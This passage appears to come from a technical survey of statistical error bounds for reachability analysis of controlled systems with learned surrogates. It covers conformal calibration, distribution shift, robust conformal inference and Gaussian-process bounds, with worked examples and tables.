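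Geng and colleagues also let the failure probability differ between regions, as long as the total is $\alpha$. This made little difference for the mountain car with seven regions, and it reduced the area of the racing car's reachable set by less than 2% with nine. To limit the splitting, they merge similar pieces of the reachable set into one enclosure. Allowing at most 25 pieces instead of 300 cut the racing car's computing time from 212 to 49 hours, but it also reduced the proven distance from the wall to 9 centimetres.

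### Average coverage at a finer scale

A learned scale factor lets the bound vary continuously with the state instead of by region. An engineer trains a function $\sigma(x)$ to predict the typical size of the error, fixes it, and then calibrates a quantile $q$ of the ratio of the actual error to $\sigma(x)$. The bound is $q\,\sigma(x)$. The ratios are exchangeable for any fixed $\sigma$, so the coverage guarantee holds even if $\sigma$ is badly wrong, but the guarantee is still an average over all states.

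Suppose a robot makes 90% of its runs on a smooth floor, where the error is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.02, and 10% on gravel, where it is uniform between 0 and 0.10. The table shows three choices of $\sigma$, assuming plenty of calibration data. All three have an average coverage of exactly 95%.

| $\sigma$ on smooth floor, on gravel | Bound on smooth floor | Bound on gravel | Coverage on smooth floor | Coverage on gravel |
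|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (no scaling) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.02, 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.02, 0.10 | 0.019 | 0.095 | 95% | 95% |

In the second row, $\sigma$ underestimates the error on gravel, which could easily happen if there were few training runs there. This $\sigma$ halves the bound on the smooth floor but gives only 50% coverage on gravel. Only the last choice gives 95% coverage on both surfaces, and conformal prediction doesn't require or check that $\sigma$ is this accurate. Even a $\sigma$ that matched the average error on each surface would not ensure 95% coverage on both if the errors on gravel had a longer tail, because the same threshold $q$ applies to both surfaces.

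Separate thresholds for smooth floor and gravel would fix this example, but coverage would still hold only on average within each region, and each region needs its own calibration data. For 95% coverage of a whole run, each of $M$ regions needs at least $20M - 1$ trajectories that enter it. Dividing each of four coordinates into five parts gives 625 regions, each needing at least 12,499 trajectories. If one run in ten enters a typical region, that takes about 125,000 runs. Counting a run that never enters a region as having zero error there reduces the total to 12,499 runs, but the threshold for a rarely visited region can then be zero.

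Regions without data also need a bound, because an enclosure may reach them even if no recorded run did. Geng and colleagues merge each empty region with the neighbour that has the lowest threshold. The coverage guarantee can still hold, since new runs will rarely enter those regions either, but no measurement supports the bound there. A Lipschitz bound instead grows with distance from the data.

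## When the closed loop visits states unlike the calibration data

A conformal threshold, the largest held-out residual and every other statistical error term share one premise: the errors met in use follow the same distribution as the errors in the calibration data. Four common changes break it:

- An engineer changes the controller after calibration, and the new inputs take the plant to other states.
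- An optimiser tunes the controller or planner on the surrogate and is drawn to states where the surrogate is too optimistic.
- The runs start from a different distribution of initial states.
- The calibration trajectories come from a simulator, and the plant behaves differently.

A change in the distribution of initial states is often the easiest to handle, because the engineer may know both the old and new distributions. Suppose the plant and controller stay the same, and no set of initial states becomes more than $c$ times as probable as before. The bound on the failure probability then rises from $\alpha$ to $c\alpha$, for example from 1% to 3% for $c = 3$. Weighted conformal prediction can restore the original coverage by giving more weight to calibration trajectories whose initial states are now more common.

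### Recalibrating under the final controller

Suppose a vehicle crosses a yard on tarmac or on gravel. The surrogate's largest position error in a run is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.2 metres on tarmac, and between 0.5 and 1.0 metres on gravel, where training data were scarce. The calibration runs used an exploratory controller that took the gravel route 2% of the time, so with plenty of data the 95% threshold is 0.194 metres. A hand-tuned controller takes gravel more often. A controller produced by an optimiser always takes it, because the surrogate underestimates wheel slip and predicts a faster run there.

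| Controller | Runs on gravel | Coverage with the old threshold | Threshold after recalibration | Coverage after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2% | 95% | 0.194 m | 95% |
| Hand-tuned | 50% | 48% | 0.95 m | 95% |
| Optimised on the surrogate | 100% | 0% | 0.975 m | 95% |

Recalibrating on fresh runs under the final controller solves the problem in both cases, because the calibration runs and the later runs then come from the same distribution. The controller has to stay unchanged after that, because if the engineer retunes it after seeing the wider flowpipe, the new threshold will have been computed from runs of the old controller.

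### When the error bound is part of the controller

Some controllers use the error bound to choose their inputs, so every recalibration changes the controller. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make a safe system unsafe. In its example, the state $x$ is one-dimensional and unsafe below 0. The model is $\dot x = u$, but the plant is $\dot x = -(1+x)u$, so from any safe state, every nonzero input moves the plant in the opposite direction to the model's prediction.

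The calibration runs start between 0 and 1 and apply the constant input $-0.3$ for two seconds. The plant moves upwards, away from danger, and the 90% quantile of the largest model error is 1.34. A controller that allows for an error of this size applies an input of at least 0.84, which should move the state upwards according to the model. But in every run with this controller, the plant drops below 0 and the largest error is at least 2.68, twice the allowance.

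Recalibrating under this controller would give a valid flowpipe that reaches the unsafe states, so a verifier would not certify the controller as safe. But if the controller then used the new threshold, it would push harder in the wrong direction, and the error would grow again.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid this by limiting how far each update can outrun its data. Let $r_j$ be the error margin in the current controller and $q_j$ the threshold from runs under that controller. The next margin $r$ must satisfy

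$$r \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r - r_j|,$$

where $\kappa$ limits how much the largest error along a trajectory can change per unit change in the margin. For $r_j = 2$, $q_j = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.3$, the smallest permitted margin is about 1.23. With confidence $1-\delta$ over the calibration runs, the next controller's error then exceeds its margin with probability at most $\alpha$.

In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles and a 90% coverage target, a margin calibrated once covered 66.8% of runs. Using each new threshold directly as the next margin raised coverage to 87.2%, and adding the allowance for the update raised it to 99.8%. All three methods avoided the obstacles in every run, so the experiment supports the error bound but doesn't show that avoiding the obstacles required it.

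The constant $\kappa$ comes from Lipschitz constants of the plant, model and controller, and its general formula grows exponentially with the duration of the run. The guarantee therefore depends on Lipschitz constants, which conformal prediction otherwise avoids. It also covers only one update at a time, so over the experiment's 20 rounds, each with 95% confidence, the theorem supports only $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ confidence that every margin is valid.

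*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) earlier used this approach for a car among pedestrians who react to its movements. In that work, the first controller must already be safe, for instance by keeping very far from everyone.

### Scores that depend less on the controller

The choice of score can reduce the loss of coverage under a new controller. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* scores a trajectory by the error of a prediction that starts from the true initial state and uses the inputs the plant actually received. The reachable sets allow for every input in a given range. If the plant is linear with additive noise, part of the error comes from the noise, which the controller cannot influence, and the rest from inaccuracies in the fitted model. If the error from the fitted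 model is at most $\rho$, raising the threshold from $q$ to $q + 2\rho$ extends the guarantee to every controller whose inputs stay in the range and every distribution on the initial set.

The paper compares this score with two alternatives on a five-dimensional linear system. The first alternative measures how far a trajectory lies outside the model's predicted sets, and the second fits boxes directly to the recorded states. The table gives the average share of trajectories inside the sets when the target is 95%.

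| Test trajectories | Prediction error | Distance outside predicted sets | Boxes around states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as calibration | 100% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Starts at corners of the initial set | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| New feedback controller | 100% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Corner starts and extreme constant inputs | 100% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

The sets computed from the prediction error have about six times the volume of the others, but they lose almost no coverage. This result depends on an accurate model. The experiments used the threshold without the extra $2\rho$, and the paper leaves bounding the model error from data to future work. For a neural surrogate of a nonlinear plant, model error can make up most of the score, as it does for the vehicle on gravel.

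### A stricter quantile for a bounded shift

Recalibration is impossible if the only available trajectories come from a simulator. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh handle this case with robust conformal inference, which assumes a limit on how far the plant's trajectory distribution $Q$ is from the simulator's distribution $P$. The limit applies to an f-divergence,

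$$D_\varphi(Q \,\|\, P) = \int \varphi\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right) dP \le \tau,$$

where $\varphi$ is a convex function with $\varphi(1) = 0$. The distributions that satisfy this form a ball of radius $\tau$ around $P$. Choosing $\varphi(z) = |z-1|/2$ gives the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same event.

Reducing each trajectory to a score cannot increase the divergence, so the two score distributions are also within $\tau$ of each other. In total variation, a threshold that covers a share $1-\alpha+\tau$ of simulated trajectories therefore covers at least $1-\alpha$ of real ones. With a correction for $m$ calibration trajectories, the allowed miss rate becomes

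$$\bar\alpha = 1 - \Big(1 + \frac1m\Big)(1 - \alpha + \tau).$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$, $\tau = 0.03$ and $m = 1{,}000$, this is $1 - 1.001 \times 0.98 \approx 0.019$, and the threshold is the 982nd smallest score. The last two columns of the table show how much the stricter quantile raises the threshold for the exponential and long-tailed error distributions from the earlier comparison with the union bound.

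| $\tau$ | Adjusted miss rate | Rank of the threshold | Threshold, exponential errors | Threshold, long-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 | 952 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.039 | 962 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| 0.03 | 0.019 | 982 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| 0.04 | 0.009 | 992 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| 0.05 or more | none | none | infinite | infinite |

When $\tau \ge 0.05$, no number of trajectories gives a finite threshold, because a shift of this size could give 5% of real trajectories arbitrarily large errors. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), which applies robust conformal prediction to systems as they run, also notes that the method works only for some combinations of data size, failure probability and shift.

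The method therefore suits small shifts, such as slightly stronger noise. In the yard example, the total variation distance between the exploratory controller's error distribution and the hand-tuned controller's is 0.48, and for the optimised controller it is 0.98. Both distances are too large for a useful correction.

### Training the surrogate for the quantile

A stricter quantile makes a long error tail more expensive, so the 2024 method also changes how the surrogate is trained. The network predicts all $nK$ numbers of a trajectory from the initial state. As in the trajectory scores described earlier, the score $s$ is the largest weighted residual, but here gradient descent learns the weights $w_j$ together with the network. It also learns a number $q$ that estimates the $1-\bar\alpha$ quantile of the scores. The loss has two parts:

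$$c\sum_i \Big[(1-\bar\alpha)\max(s_i - q, 0) + \bar\alpha\max(q - s_i, 0)\Big] + q\sum_{j=1}^{nK}\frac{1}{w_j}.$$

The first part moves $q$ towards the quantile. For $\bar\alpha = 0.05$, a score above $q$ has 19 times the weight of a score below it, so the upward and downward effects balance when 5% of scores are above $q$. The second part is the sum of the error box's half-widths. Minimising it shrinks the box the verifier later adds, whereas an ordinary squared-error loss can leave a few very large errors. The large constant $c$ keeps $q$ close to the quantile.

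A second data set then tightens the weights. For each component $j$, the new value of $1/w_j$ is the largest ratio of that component's residual to the trajectory's score. This removes unused width without raising any score in that data set. A third set, from the simulator, provides the final threshold.

On a two-dimensional periodic system, this training gave a visibly tighter flowpipe than training with squared error. The squared-error version also used simpler weights, based on the largest training residuals, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

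### Coverage under stronger noise

To test the correction for shift, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh increased the noise in two simulated systems, a hovering quadcopter with 12 coordinates and an unstable oscillator. They calibrated each flowpipe on 10,000 trajectories from the original simulator. "Ordinary" calibration in the table is set for the target coverage without correcting for the shift.

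| System and noise variance | Target | Assumed $\tau$ | Estimated shift | Scores covered, ordinary | Scores covered, robust | Trajectories in flowpipe, ordinary | Trajectories in flowpipe, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, × 1.8 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.145 | 70.9% | 88.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Quadcopter, × 2.2 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.240 | 49.6% | 80.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Oscillator, × 1.9 | 77% | 0.225 | 0.209 | 55.7% | 95.9% | 56.5% | 95.9% |

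The oscillator gives the clearest evidence that the correction matters, because 43% of its trajectories fell outside the flowpipe when the shift was ignored. For the quadcopter, the flowpipes with and without the correction were both loose enough to contain every test trajectory.

The targets are low because the guaranteed coverage has to be reduced to allow for the shift. To guarantee 77% coverage for the oscillator, the method had to cover 99.5% of the simulator's trajectories. Observed coverage was much higher than the guarantee because the total variation bound allows for the worst case, where all the shifted probability lands above the threshold. In this test, a shift of about 0.21 reduced coverage by less than four percentage points. The experiments did not test changes to the controllers or initial distributions.

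### Where the radius comes from

The guarantee holds only if the user supplies a large enough $\tau$. The journal version of the paper acknowledges that $\tau$ is usually unknown in advance and suggests estimating it from data. In the experiments, the authors fixed $\tau$ first and then chose the noise to keep the shift within $\tau$. They checked the shift with 300,000 trajectories, which was possible because the "real" system was another simulation.

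Simulator data alone cannot establish $\tau$, because the same simulated trajectories are compatible with a plant that matches the simulator exactly and with one whose brakes fail in every run. Estimating $\tau$ requires trajectories from the plant, and those could calibrate the flowpipe directly. If 59 independent runs of the plant all stay inside a flowpipe fixed beforehand, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its coverage is at least 95%, without knowing $\tau$.

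Robust conformal inference is more convincing as a sensitivity analysis. A flowpipe with 99.5% coverage in simulation has at least 95% coverage on the plant for any total variation shift up to 0.045. The calculation does not show whether a shift of that size is plausible, but an engineer can judge that separately.

*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) replaces the single radius with an assumed drift rate, the most that the total variation distance between error distributions can grow per unit of distance in state and input. It also gives each calibration point a weight. If the drift rate is 0.1 and the weighted average distance to the calibration points is 0.1, coverage falls by at most $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 2$ percentage points. Extending the bound to a tube whose longest axis is 0.2 can lower coverage by up to another four points. The loss is smaller near the data, but the assumed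 drift rate still needs to be justified.

### Bounds without a sampling distribution

A valid Lipschitz or certified error bound holds throughout its domain. Changing the controller or initial distribution therefore requires a new flowpipe, but the same error bound still applies if the inflated sets stay in that domain and the bound covers the new inputs.

The guarantee no longer holds once the system leaves the domain, but the verifier can use the computed sets to detect this. If the yard vehicle's domain contains only tarmac, a flowpipe that reaches gravel fails the check. A conformal flowpipe for the same vehicle doesn't allow this check, because the computed sets don't depend on whether the calibration runs resemble the new ones.

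Neither kind of bound stays valid if the plant changes, for example through worn tyres or a heavier load. A certificate still holds for the reference equations, but those equations now describe the plant less accurately. If the change adds at most 0.05 to a one-step error of 0.02, a bound of 0.07 is sound again, but with $L = 1.1$ the accumulated bound after 20 steps rises from 1.15 to about 4.0.

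### Updating the bound during operation

In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) update the error bound while the system runs. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, which returns a prediction $\mu_n(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_n(z)$ for each pair $z$ of state and input after $n$ updates. The error bound in each coordinate is $b_n\,\sigma_n(z)$, where $b_n$ is a known factor, so the bound is small where the system has collected data.

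With probability at least $1-\delta$, this bound holds simultaneously for all pairs in the domain and after all updates. The controller may therefore use past data to decide where to go next, even though doing so would break the exchangeability that conformal prediction needs. The planner permits only inputs that are safe for every plant consistent with all the bounds so far. New data can shrink this set of plants but never enlarge it, so plans become less cautious as the system learns.

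The guarantee requires bounded noise and a known limit $B$ on each coordinate's norm in a function space determined by the Gaussian process. Rougher functions have larger norms, so declaring $B$ is much like declaring a Lipschitz constant. The factor $b_n$ starts at $B + \sqrt{2\ln(n_x/\delta)}$ for $n_x$ coordinates and grows with the data. For $B = 1$, four coordinates and $\delta = 0.05$, the starting value is about 4. Prajapat and colleagues note that other probabilistic models would work if they came with a similar bound, but an ordinary neural surrogate does not.

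The method also assumes that the plant stays the same. If a drone picks up a load, the method keeps using the earlier bounds, which may permanently exclude the drone's new dynamics. Adaptive conformal prediction can respond to this by raising the threshold after a miss and lowering it after successes. However, it only limits the average miss rate over time, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that this generally gives no probabilistic guarantee for control. With a 5% target over 1,000 steps, all of the roughly 50 permitted misses could come just after the drone picks up the load.
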